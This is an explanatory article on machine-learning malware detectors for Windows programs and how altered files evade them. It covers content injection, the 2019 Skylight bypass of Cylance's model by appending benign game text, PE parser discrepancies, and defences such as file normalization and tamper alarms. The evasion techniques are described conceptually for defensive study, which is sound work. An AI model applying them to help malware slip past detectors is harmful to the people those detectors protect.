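# Defending Machine-Learning Malware Detectors on Endpoints Against Manipulated Files

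## How a learned detector judges a file and how it is misled

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal passwords or encrypt a company's files for ransom. Laptops and servers, which security engineers call endpoints, usually run a program that inspects files and blocks the harmful ones. For a long time these antivirus programs relied mainly on signatures, fixed patterns that identify a file as known malware. Someone has to find and study a malicious file before it can have a signature, and new ones appear in very large numbers. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, counted an average of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024, as Eljamal and Hendawi report in *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

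Vendors therefore added learned detectors, which are models trained on large collections of malicious and benign files to score how malicious a new file looks. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) trace such detectors for Windows programs back to at least 2001. Attackers responded by altering their malware so that a detector misjudges it but the program still does its work. Engineers now defend against altered malware in the code that reads a file, in the choice of what the model measures, in hand-written rules beside the model, and on the vendors' own servers.

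Better judgement of files helps only when an intruder uses a malicious file. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. In such intrusions, attackers use valid passwords and the administrative tools already on the machine. Attackers still use malicious files, though, and the company counted 563% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024 in which a fake CAPTCHA page tricked someone into downloading and running malware.

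### One program, from file to verdict

Most of the research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. EMBER is a public collection of measurements from 1.1 million PE files. Anderson and Roth printed the full record of one of them, a 33,334-byte console program first seen in January 2017.

A PE file opens with a DOS header, kept for compatibility, which ends with a pointer to the PE header. The PE header gives the processor type and the number of sections. An "optional" header, which a program needs in order to run, gives the size of the code, the address where execution starts, and the location of further tables. One of these tables lists the functions the program imports from Windows libraries. Next comes a section table with the name, position and size of each section, followed by the sections, which hold the code, data, and resources such as icons. Some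 files have extra bytes after the last section, called the overlay. The loader, the part of Windows that copies a program into memory and starts it, ignores them.

Because the loader follows pointers, almost everything after the DOS header can be moved without changing what the program does, as Raff, Barker and colleagues point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). There is also room for extra data in the unused space between sections, in new sections, and in the overlay.

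Before a model can use any of this, a parser has to turn the bytes into named fields. Malware is harder to parse than ordinary software because it often ignores the specification and exploits bugs. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2018 collection, takes advantage of this by recording the parser's errors and warnings in 88 of the model's inputs.

For the example program the parser finds 41 imported functions, no exported ones and no digital signature. The header gives a compilation date in April 2013, nearly four years before the file appeared, which proves little, since whoever builds a program can put any date there. The section with the code is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of 6.37. Entropy measures how random the bytes look:

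H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. It runs from 0, when all bytes are the same, to 8, when all 256 values are equally common. Eljamal and Hendawi found that benign programs cluster between about 5.8 and 6.3, while compressed or encrypted content comes close to 8, so the code section of the example looks ordinary.

Each of these measured properties is called a feature. EMBER has eight groups of features, three of which need no parser: counts of each byte value, a table that relates byte values to local entropy, and statistics on readable text. In the example, 3,818 bytes (about 11%) are zeros, and none of the 170 text strings is a web address. A model needs the same number of inputs for every file, but programs can import any number of functions from an open-ended list. Anderson and Roth solve this by hashing, which uses a fixed formula to assign each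 pair of library and function to one of 1,024 slots. Two functions sometimes share a slot. The whole record becomes a list of 2,351 numbers (2,568 in the 2024 edition).

The model that turns the list into a score is a set of decision trees. A tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about feature values, such as whether the file is larger than some size, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Training adds the trees one after another, each one fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, write the result as a sum:

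f(x) = Σ βₘ b(x; γₘ)

Here x is the list of features, b(x; γₘ) is tree number m with its questions γₘ, and βₘ is its weight. Anderson and Roth's model has 100 trees and gives a score between 0 and 1. Somebody then has to choose a threshold. At 0.871, a program that scores 0.9 counts as malicious and one that scores 0.8 as benign. (Nobody can check the verdict on the example program: it is one of 300,000 files that EMBER leaves without a label.)

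### Networks that read raw bytes

Designing features takes people who know the file format well, and someone has to revise the features as malware authors change their habits. Raff and colleagues tried to avoid this work with MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, up to about two million of them, without a parser. It first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because bytes with nearby values, such as 65 and 66, are not similar in any useful sense. Then 128 filters pass over the file, each covering 500 bytes at a time. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a telltale block counts wherever it is in the file. The last layers turn the 128 responses into a score.

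This design handles files whose parts can move around well, but the network has no built-in way to distinguish the bytes Windows will run from the rest. It applies the same filters to the code and to text copied from a benign program into the overlay.

Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the programs behind EMBER, and it did slightly worse than their trees, detecting 92.2% of the malicious files against 92.99% at the same low rate of false alarms. Training MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors, while the trees took three hours after a laptop had spent 20 hours extracting the features. Newer networks have improved on MalConv. MalwareFormer, which uses the transformer architecture of today's language models, reads only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It wrongly flagged 1.94% of benign files and missed 1.42% of malicious ones, but its developers, Eljamal and Hendawi, compared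 it only with older byte-reading networks. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files for *EXE-Bench*, and trees on EMBER features still came first overall.

### What a threshold costs

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign files it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

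A false positive rate of 1% sounds small, and researchers often compare models at that setting. But nearly all the files on a working computer are benign, and 1% of a million benign files is 10,000 false alarms. Suppose that a company's machines meet a million benign files and a thousand malicious ones. Anderson and Roth's published rates then give the following:

| False positive rate | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
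|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 982 of 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 930 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 48% |

The stricter threshold lets 52 more malicious files through but gives the company 9,000 fewer false alarms. Any of those alarms could block a payroll program or delete a system file. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks call for a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. AV-Comparatives tests commercial products on clean files as well as on malware, and its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) notes that no product is immune to false alarms. Vendors also keep allowlists of files that count as benign whatever the model's score. The need to avoid false alarms limits what a defender can do about altered malware, because lowering the threshold to catch more of it would also flood the customer with alarms.

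Published detection rates also somewhat overstate how well the models work. EMBER counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, and Anderson and Roth themselves call the collection relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues required five, and their tree model detected 94.48% at a 1% false positive rate. They then gathered 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had missed at first. On these files, the model's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every malicious file scores higher than every benign one, was 0.57, against 0.997 on the ordinary test files. Part of that drop occurs because the measure falls when malicious files are rare in the test. Rarity can't explain all of it, because the model scored 0.90 on an even smaller group, 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data,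 tested against the same benign files.

That second result is an example of drift, the loss of accuracy as new software and malware come to differ from what the model learned. Drift happens without anyone trying to fool the model.

### Reading a file or running it

The methods described so far are static analysis, which judges a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and judges its behavior, such as the files it opens, the servers it contacts, and any hidden code it unpacks in memory. Static analysis can never be complete, because no procedure can correctly classify every possible program as malicious or harmless from the file alone. Its advantage is that it can stop a program before it has done anything.

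Dynamic analysis, which runs a file in a sandbox and observes its behaviour, seems the sounder method, and Raff and colleagues expected it to be part of any long-term solution. But some malware detects the sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour while inside it. Other malware needs conditions that the sandbox lacks, or waits longer than the time limit. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking signatures takes hundredths of a second per file, a static model fractions of a second, and dynamic analysis often several seconds. It also reports that dynamic models on their own often do worse than static ones.

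Products therefore tend to run the checks that use the fewest resources first. The static model may have two thresholds, so that the product treats files with very low scores as safe and files with very high scores as malicious, and sends only the uncertain ones to the sandbox. This saves resources, but an attacker who pushes a file's score below the lower threshold avoids the sandbox.

### Why altering a program is unlike altering a picture

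Most work on how to mislead models concerns images. An attacker usually changes an image's pixels by tiny amounts, within a fixed limit, so that a person still sees the same picture. Malware attackers have no such limit because the victim does not look at the bytes. They may double the size of the file as long as the program still runs and does its damage. The alterations in *EXE-Bench* therefore range from a rewritten header to megabytes of added data.

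It is usually easier to add features to a malicious file than to remove them. Incer and colleagues point out that a malware author can easily import functions the program never uses, but dropping a function it does use means finding another way to do the same job. Digital signatures are an exception, because anyone can strip one from a program but hardly any malware author can obtain one from a trusted issuer. Attackers therefore usually rely on content injection, which means adding material that the malware does not need in order to run, often taken from benign programs. Criminals use this technique as well as researchers, and Microsoft says attackers "routinely" add clean features to malware to mislead its models.

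The example program shows why this can work. Appending 33,334 nonzero bytes would double the file size and reduce the share of zeros from 11% to 6% without changing what the program does. A model that has learned to treat some properties as signs of benign software will lower a file's score as those properties accumulate, whatever else the file contains.

Packing is one large exception to the rule about removal. An attacker who packs a program compresses or encrypts its contents so that they reappear only when it runs, which removes most of the static evidence at once. The high entropy that remains doesn't reliably indicate malware, because plenty of legitimate software is packed or compressed too. MalwareFormer had in effect learned to treat signs of packing as evidence of malware. On files with an entropy between 7 and 8, it missed only 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of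 the benign files.

Attackers' incentives are also one-sided, because they make money when malware passes as benign but seldom when a detector mistakes a benign program for malware. Defenders can therefore ignore changes to a file that only raise its malware score and concentrate on those that lower it.

### Changing the file and changing its features

It is easy to test a model by altering a file's list of features and watching the score, but a real attacker has to alter the file itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the difference. If z is the file and φ is the step that extracts features, then the features are x = φ(z). An attack on the features looks for a change δ such that x + δ gets a benign score. For software, φ generally can't be reversed to obtain a file from x + δ, because many different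 files share the same features and some lists of features belong to no working program. The attacker therefore has to transform the file, extract its features again and check the score.

Each transformation also brings what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, changes that the attacker did not want but cannot avoid. An additional import, for instance, also alters the byte counts and possibly the file size. They hold a real attack to four conditions:

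- The attacker must have the means to make the change automatically.
- The program must keep its behaviour, which in practice means that it passes a set of tests, since no general method can prove two programs equivalent.
- The result must look plausible to an analyst who inspects it.
- The change must survive whatever processing happens before the model scores the file.

Defenders can use the last condition. If part of a file can be removed without affecting the program, the detector can discard it before judging the file.

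These conditions affect how far a published robustness figure, the share of altered malware that a detector still catches, can be trusted. A test on features alone may count attacks that no one could carry out. If it also caps the size of the change, as tests on images do, it may miss the large additions that real attackers make freely. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that this second problem is serious. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, they automatically altered malicious apps to evade both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce.

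*EXE-Bench* measures robustness on real files. For a budget ε, it calculates the fraction of altered files that differ from their originals by at most ε inserted or replaced bytes and that the detector still flags. Raising ε shows whether a detector fails after a few changed bytes or only after megabytes of changes.

### What the attacker knows

A detector's measured robustness also depends on the attacker. Even someone who knows nothing about the product can evade it, because malware altered to fool one model often fools others.

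| What the attacker knows | How the attacker works |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | Alters malware until it fools a stand-in model, then tries it on the real product |
| Only the verdicts or scores | Submits many variants and keeps those that do better |
| Some of the layers, such as the signatures or the static model | Tests variants privately against copies of those layers |
| The whole system | Calculates which changes lower the score most |

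The third row deserves the most attention on endpoints because vendors install signatures and often a static model on the customer's machine, and an attacker can be a customer. Partial knowledge was already enough to beat a commercial product from the vendor Cylance in 2019. Ponte and colleagues tested their own layered detector, OBELISK, and found that better-informed attackers produced more effective altered malware. They did not test attacks on the dynamic layer because stable public tools were lacking, so their results provide little evidence of how well that layer would withstand a deliberate attack.

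Attackers who see only the detector's verdicts are slowed down, because a full chain of checks can take several seconds per file and finding a version that evades detection may require hundreds of attempts. Incer and colleagues cautiously assume that the attacker has the complete model and unlimited tries. That is a reasonable starting point for a model that ships to millions of laptops. It is less clearly right for dynamic analysis on the vendor's servers, which the attacker cannot copy. But those servers take time to respond, and malware that gets past the local layers may already be running by then.

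## The 2019 Cylance bypass and the vendor's three fixes

In 2019, two researchers beat Cylance's product using only a copy of the software, which any customer had. Cylance relied on a learned detector more heavily than most companies did. Its business product, CylancePROTECT, used a neural network as the main test of whether a file was malicious, and the company claimed that the product could detect new malware two years before anyone had written it. BlackBerry bought Cylance in 2019 in a $1.4 billion deal, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

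Some evidence supported the claim. In a test that Cylance paid the laboratory SE Labs to run, a 2015 version of the software detected ransomware and other programs that first appeared between 2016 and 2018. That is a good result against drift, but the people who wrote those programs had not studied Cylance's model to fool it, so the test provides little evidence of how well the software detects malware from attackers who have.

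On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to make the network accept most malware as benign. The analysis and write-up took about a week. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy says they wanted to test the idea of "pure AI" protection, and Cylance's product was well known and easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's, but that was harder.

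### The product as Skylight reconstructed it

The installed software contained the whole detector: the trained network, the code that measures a file's features, and a log of scores. Ashkenazy and Zini could therefore score any file privately, as often as they liked. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most benign.

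A parser first measured the file. Some measurements were simple, such as the number and names of the sections, while others took more processing, such as the number of imported functions that help one program inject code into another. The product then compared each measurement with a stored list of known values, and each match raised or lowered some of the 7,000 feature values the network took as input. For the compilation date alone, the list held 3,523 date ranges.

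Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, gave Vice a much larger number, 4 million features. Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that Cylance had started from a very large set and kept the 7,000 most useful ones, which would explain the difference.

The network itself was small. It turned the 7,000 values into a score by three matrix multiplications:

s = g₃(C g₂(B g₁(A x)))

Here x is the list of feature values and A, B and C are tables of weights. Multiplying by A turns the 7,000 values into 256 weighted sums, multiplying by B turns those into another 256, and multiplying by C turns the result into a single number. After each multiplication, a function g maps the sums into a fixed range. The three tables hold about 1.86 million weights. The result s lies between −1 and 1, and the log showed it multiplied by 1,000.

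A second mechanism could then overrule the network. Cylance had stored a few dozen reference points, which it called centroids, each standing for one family of programs. The product rescaled a file's features to values between −3 and +3 and calculated the distance to each reference point:

d = √Σ(uᵢ − cᵢ)²

where u is the file's rescaled list and c is the stored one. If the distance was below a threshold, the file took the verdict that Cylance had assigned to that family, benign or malicious, whatever the network's score. Ashkenazy and Zini could only guess at the reason. They thought that the network had been making mistakes on certain programs and that Cylance, short of time, had added exceptions to correct them.

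### Why text from a game changed the score

The two researchers soon gave up the idea of disguising malware as a program on the exemption list. A file's distance from an exempted program depended on thousands of features, some of which are very hard to change in finished software. They looked instead for features that were easy to change and had a large effect on the network.

Text fitted that description because attackers can add it freely, and the product looked up every text string in a file in a large table, where each match changed some feature values. One entry on the exemption list, a popular online game, was a clue to which text might help. If Cylance had had trouble with false alarms on that game, it might also have retrained the network to score the game as benign, and the network might then treat the game's text as a sign of benign software in any file.

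Ashkenazy and Zini confirmed the guess by adding text from the game to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool attackers use to steal passwords. The file's score rose from −852 to 999.

The file still had all its malicious features, but the network adds up weighted evidence, and the game's text supplied enough benign evidence to outweigh them. If the last g is tanh, as the range from −1 to 1 suggests, the original score of −0.852 corresponds to a final sum of about −1.3 and the new score of 0.9999 to about +4.9. The text would then have moved the sum almost five times as far as it needed to reach zero.

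*Adversarial ML*, a set of 2019 slides by Cylance employees Slawinski and Fu, compares this kind of weakness to a model that recognizes wolves by the snow in the photograph. If most of the wolf pictures in the training data contain snow, the model learns to use white pixels as evidence of a wolf, even though snow is no part of what makes an animal a wolf. For software, the slides' examples of such "snow features" include certain strings, header information and file size.

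The researchers used the exemption list only to work out where to look. The network itself gave the altered file its high score, and deleting the list would not have fixed the network.

### How often it worked

Ashkenazy and Zini reported that the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. They then tried it on 384 malicious files from online collections. Adding the text raised the average score from −920 to 630. Vice put the share that escaped detection at about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put it at "over 83%", which is probably the same result rounded differently. Adding the text more than once raised the average to 750 and the share to 88.54% (340 files), which they summarized as "close to 90%".

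The vendor's own, much lower figure appears in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public note from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities.

| Who gives the figure | Share of malware that escaped | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vice | About 84% | Skylight's 384 files |
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% | The same files with the text added repeatedly |
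| CERT/CC | About 85% | The success rate reported for the bypass |
| Cylance, as reported by CERT/CC | 50% | The company's internal tests |

It is unclear why the last figure is so different, because CERT/CC gives neither the number of files nor the method behind it. Cylance may have used different malware or a different version of the text. Skylight's collection was also not a random sample of the malware that customers encounter.

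CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort "either way", and arithmetic supports this. An attacker usually needs only one program to get through. With a 50% success rate and four suitable programs to try, at least one would get through 94% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

### The dispute over "universal"

Skylight called its method a universal bypass, meaning that the same added text worked on almost any malicious program. Ashkenazy and Zini had evaded other antivirus products before, but each time they had needed skill and time to adapt the particular file to the particular product. The new method could be used by someone who knew nothing about the malware.

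BlackBerry Cylance (2019) at first confirmed a problem that let attackers bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July the company narrowed this to "one of the anti-malware components", bypassed only "in certain circumstances", and denied that the bypass was universal. It also said that CylancePROTECT had other protections, including controls on scripts, attached devices and memory misuse.

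The company's phrase "certain circumstances" was technically accurate, since 44 of the 384 files were still detected after repeated additions, but it understated the problem, because the bypass worked on half of the malware in the company's own tests. The other protections do not seem to have helped much. Ashkenazy and Zini ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and nothing stopped it. Permeh told Vice that the product had signatures and hand-written heuristics but that the AI took precedence over them, which would limit their use as a backup.

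Ashkenazy thought the method's success on other companies' products would depend on how much weight each product gave to its model. He considered Symantec and Trend Micro safe from this kind of attack because they relied less on AI, and he suspected that Deep Instinct and Endgame might be open to a similar one. He had not tested any of the four. Endgame later co-sponsored a public contest, described in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, in which contestants had full access to three open-source models and had to alter fifty malicious programs so that they evaded the models and still worked.

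The two sides also disagreed about how Skylight had published its findings. Researchers usually give a vendor time to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. Ashkenazy and Zini gave no warning because they did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. They did withhold the name of the game, and they later gave the company the technical details it needed. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the decision "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had lost its credibility as a result. The way Skylight disclosed the bypass has no bearing on whether it worked, which the vendor had already conceded.

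### The three fixes

On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry Cylance announced three changes.

The company added anti-tampering controls to the parser to detect manipulated features before they could affect the score, but it did not explain how the controls worked. A parser can, for example, ignore text in parts of a file that the program never uses.

It also changed the model "to detect when certain features become proportionally overweight". This addresses the Mimikatz case, in which one kind of evidence outweighed all the rest. It is unclear from this wording whether the new model limits the influence of such features or treats their dominance as a warning sign. Slawinski and Fu say CylancePROTECT includes a defense of the second kind, in which the model learns what its training files normally look like, so that a file altered to trick it stands out as very improbable.

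Finally, the company removed the features that were "most susceptible to tampering". An attacker gains nothing by altering something that the model no longer measures. But Cylance had chosen those features because they helped to separate malicious files from benign ones, so removing them left the model with less information. Ashkenazy told Vice that the bias towards games was "there for a reason", namely false alarms on games, and he doubted that Cylance could retrain the model without losing accuracy somewhere. Permeh expected the retraining to be fairly quick. The announcement doesn't show whether accuracy fell, because it gives no detection rate or false positive rate from before or after the change. It also doesn't say how many features the company removed.

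Before he had seen the fixes, Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the known text, but that attackers would easily get around that. He said a lasting repair would require the company to choose the model's features again with much less reliance on text, retrain and carefully check the model, make the product harder to reverse-engineer, and remove the exemption list or reduce its influence. Cylance's three changes cover part of this. Its announcement doesn't mention the exemption list or any measure against the kind of reverse engineering that had revealed the features.

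Other vendors have chosen a different fix. Microsoft, for example, says some of its models resist added benign material because their malware score can only stay the same or rise when a file gains features.

### From the cloud to the endpoint

Cylance calculated scores both on its own servers and on the customer's machine. It could change the servers immediately, but the endpoints needed new software. Dell sold the same endpoint program as Dell Threat Defense, and Dell's dated release notes give a more detailed timeline than Cylance's own statements.

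| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Skylight publishes its findings |
| 21 July | BlackBerry Cylance says that it has fixed scoring in the cloud and will update endpoints "in the next few days" |
| 1 August | CERT/CC publishes its note |
| 14 August | Dell releases a fix for a parsing problem that allowed files to bypass the local scoring engine |
| 7 September | Skylight says that the bypass still works on the home edition |
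| 18 September | Dell releases a new model for Windows programs with extra protection against tampering |

Dell's notes do not mention Skylight, but the description and date of the August fix closely match the bypass. If it is the same problem, some endpoints went almost four weeks without a fix that had reached the cloud in three days. CERT/CC had said that any affected product that had been in contact with Cylance's servers since 21 July should already have the patch. Dell's customers may have received the new software later than Cylance's own customers did.

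After the September update, the software reanalyzed every file it had previously classified as unsafe or abnormal, but not the files it had classified as safe. If the old model had misclassified altered malware on a machine as safe, the malware could therefore have kept that verdict under the new model.

The home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus, seems to have been fixed last. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on it. The vendor had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this and asked readers with access to that edition to confirm it. The same day, they named the game and published the list of text strings, which left home users exposed to a method that anyone could copy.

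### Why CERT/CC expected further bypasses

CERT/CC accepted that the patch should stop the specific text Skylight used and make similar tricks harder to find. Cylance had removed the features that were easiest to alter, but CERT/CC judged that the remaining ones "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

Cylance's model was a neural network, and CERT/CC reasoned by analogy from similarly structured networks that researchers had repeatedly fooled in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. CERT/CC also saw some evidence that models were still fairly easy to deceive with network traffic, even though traffic must follow strict formats. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would hinder attackers.

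That gap weakens the analogy, because altered malware, unlike an altered picture, still has to run. But later evidence mostly supports CERT/CC. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, produced altered Android apps that evaded even a hardened detector. CERT/CC also expected Skylight's method of recovering the features to work on other security products that use machine learning.

It therefore advised vendors to assume that attackers will go on manipulating learned detectors, and to keep signatures, rules and other traditional methods alongside them. It also advised them to test their models with the public toolkits that generate misleading inputs. Those toolkits had been developed mainly for image models, so passing such a test would not have shown that a detector could withstand malware altered by someone who knew the file format.

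CERT/CC advised organizations using the product to install the patch and add checks elsewhere, such as on the mail server or the web proxy that handles downloads. It wrote that it was unclear whether the patch stopped all similarly easy bypasses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA pointed administrators to this advice the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). Skylight Cyber had similarly recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and checking its verdicts with older techniques, though it warned that such a product would need more computing power and more frequent updates than "pure AI" had promised.

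### The only published test of the fix

In September 2019, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that SE Labs had tested the repaired product at its request. SE Labs altered several types of common and damaging malware, using Skylight's techniques and others that attackers might plausibly try. According to BlackBerry Cylance, the product's machine-learning component detected every altered file.

This is evidence that the original trick no longer worked on the version tested, but weak evidence for anything more. The announcement does not give the number of files SE Labs used, the other techniques it tried, or the number of benign programs the new model wrongly flagged. It also leaves unclear whether the testers took the new model apart to look for its weak features, as Ashkenazy and Zini had done with the old one. That would have been the best test of CERT/CC's prediction, since an attacker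 who repeats an old trick is easier to stop than one who studies the new version. SE Labs does not appear to have published its own report, and there seems to be no other published test of the fix.

### What became of the product

BlackBerry later stopped taking new orders for the home edition through its online shop, according to its *Cylance Smart Antivirus Support*. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the Cylance endpoint business to Arctic Wolf, a company that monitors its customers' systems for security threats, for $160 million in cash, subject to adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares, according to Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised BlackBerry. Arctic Wolf (2025) announced on 3 February 2025 that the sale was complete. CylancePROTECT became Aurora Protect that April.

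The product still scores files on the customer's own machine. According to Arctic Wolf's *Aurora Protect release notes* for October 2026, a new version of the Windows software includes an updated local scoring model, PE8, which improves threat detection.

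## Parsing files so that tampering is caught or ignored

BlackBerry Cylance never explained the anti-tampering controls it added to its parser in 2019, but researchers have published several designs of their own. Anti-tampering parsing means reading a file so that changes with no effect on the program either never reach the model or count as evidence against the file. A detector can ignore bytes that Windows never uses, normalize every file by rewriting it into a standard form before scoring it, or treat signs of tampering as features or alarms.

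### When the parser and Windows disagree

A parser can ignore what Windows ignores only if it reads the file as Windows does. Microsoft's PE format specification makes this difficult, because it gives rules for well-formed files but often none for how a loader should handle malformed ones. Developers have filled these gaps differently. An attacker can therefore build a file that runs normally on Windows but that a security tool misreads or rejects as malformed.

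Nisi, Graziano and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in the Loader*, reverse-engineered the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 and wrote their checks as formal constraints, averaging 269 statements per version. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, could then generate files that one piece of software accepts and another rejects. To test the constraints, they generated 172 files at the edge of what the constraints allowed, and all of them ran on the intended version of Windows. They also collected 2,543 ordinary programs, and every program that the constraints ruled out for a Windows version failed to run on it.

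The three Windows versions differed in five of their checks. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, enforced three rules that none of those versions enforces, including a limit on the number of sections. For files with one unusual layout, Windows copies the whole file into memory unchanged, but ClamAV, the signature engine YARA and the analysis tool radare2 mistakenly followed the section table, so they could look for code in the wrong place.

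Nisi and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to read a PE file, and that tools should let the user choose which loader to imitate. Choosing the loader is easier on an endpoint than elsewhere, because the product runs on the machine it protects and can check its Windows version. A sandbox usually runs only one version, often an old one.

Attackers were already using such differences in 2020, though not often. Over 13 days that October, the researchers' rules matched 467 files sent to VirusTotal. The service was receiving about 3 million Windows programs a week, so roughly one in 12,000 matched. At least 20 antivirus products flagged 73% of the matches. Seventy-seven files exceeded ClamAV's limit on the number of sections, often by exactly one, which suggests the excess was deliberate.

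Only three of the 2,543 ordinary programs had any of these oddities, and all three contained data but no code. A malformed header of this kind is therefore a strong sign of tampering, although the sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

### Data after the last section

If someone doubles the size of the example program by appending text from a benign one, a detector that ignores unused bytes stops reading before it reaches that text. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, a detector that won the defenders' side of a contest run by Microsoft. Several of its models receive only the bytes up to the file's "virtual size", the space the program occupies once loaded. This cut is approximate because programs often take up more room in memory than on disk, so some appended bytes can fall inside the limit.

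A detector that normalizes files cuts the text off and passes the shorter file to every later step. Normalization can also fill the unused space between sections with zeros and remove header fields that the program doesn't need. The vendor has to train the model on files normalized the same way.

A detector that looks for tampering keeps the text and measures it:

r = o / s

where o is the number of bytes after the last section and s is the size of the whole file. For the altered example, r is 0.5. PEberus calls a file malicious if r is very high, if the space between sections holds anything but zeros, or if a section appears twice.

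Such measurements can also go into the model as features, as the parser warnings in EMBER2024 do. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) includes signs that someone has modified the small DOS program at the start of the file or removed a digital signature. Training then sets how much each sign counts. But other evidence can outweigh a feature, as the game's text did in Cylance's model, whereas it can't outweigh an alarm. However, every benign file that sets off an alarm becomes a false positive.

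### What normalization did in tests

Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the main published test of file normalization in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*. They trained tree-based models on EMBER features from 6,000 malicious files dated 2017 to 2019 and 6,000 benign files, and tested them on malware from 2020. They also altered that malware, without knowledge of the model, by adding content from Windows system files. For each normalization method, they trained a new model on normalized files. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

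| Clean-up before scoring | Unaltered malware | Data appended | Sections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 2.4% | 30.7% |
| Remove appended data | 50.6% | 50.6% | 39.0% |
| Strip header and debugging information | 33.2% | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| Zero the space between sections | 53.0% | 1.0% | 27.3% |
| All three | 24.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% |

Removing appended data lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware by four points, but it completely reversed the effect of an alteration that had made the model miss almost all malware. Stripping the header was a much worse trade-off because header fields, though easy to change, also help identify undisguised malware. The initial detection rate of 54.5% is low partly because the researchers had removed near-duplicates from the malware, which made the test harder.

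They also sent the files to five commercial engines through VirusTotal and reported the results without naming the companies. On one engine, appending data lowered detection from 89% to 76%. Cutting the data off raised it only to 85%, probably because the cut also removed some of the original malware's data that the engine had used. When the researchers applied all three clean-ups to unaltered malware, four of the five engines detected more of it, and one of those four rose from 82% to 93%. The figures don't include false alarms, which the clean-ups may also have increased.

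Such outside tests are almost the only evidence on commercial parsers. Vendors publish almost nothing about how their parsers work, which bytes they discard or how they handle malformed files. Researchers have to infer even the general design of commercial detectors, as Ponte and colleagues note in their work on OBELISK.

Some researchers have tried to normalize the program's code as well as the file around it. A survey, *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (2014), describes an early normalizer by Christodorescu and colleagues that unpacked programs, restored the order of their code and removed junk instructions. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes a method by Lucas and colleagues that repeatedly swaps instructions for equivalent ones and keeps the version that comes first in a fixed order, so that the original choice of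 instructions should no longer matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* (2022) reports that after Sewak and colleagues trained a normalizer on obfuscated malware, the classifier caught 60% of the variants it had previously missed. Sewak's team had also built the obfuscator, so the result is weaker evidence that the normalizer works on disguises the defenders have not seen.

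### Installers and signed programs

The loader ignores appended data, but the program can still read it. Many installers store compressed files after the last section and open their own file to read them. Malware can store its harmful part in the same way, so a detector that cuts off everything Windows doesn't load may discard that part before inspecting it.

An alarm on r has the opposite problem. An installer with 200 kilobytes of code and 50 megabytes of compressed files has an r of 99.6%, compared with 50% for the altered example. Any threshold on r that catches the altered example therefore also flags the installer.

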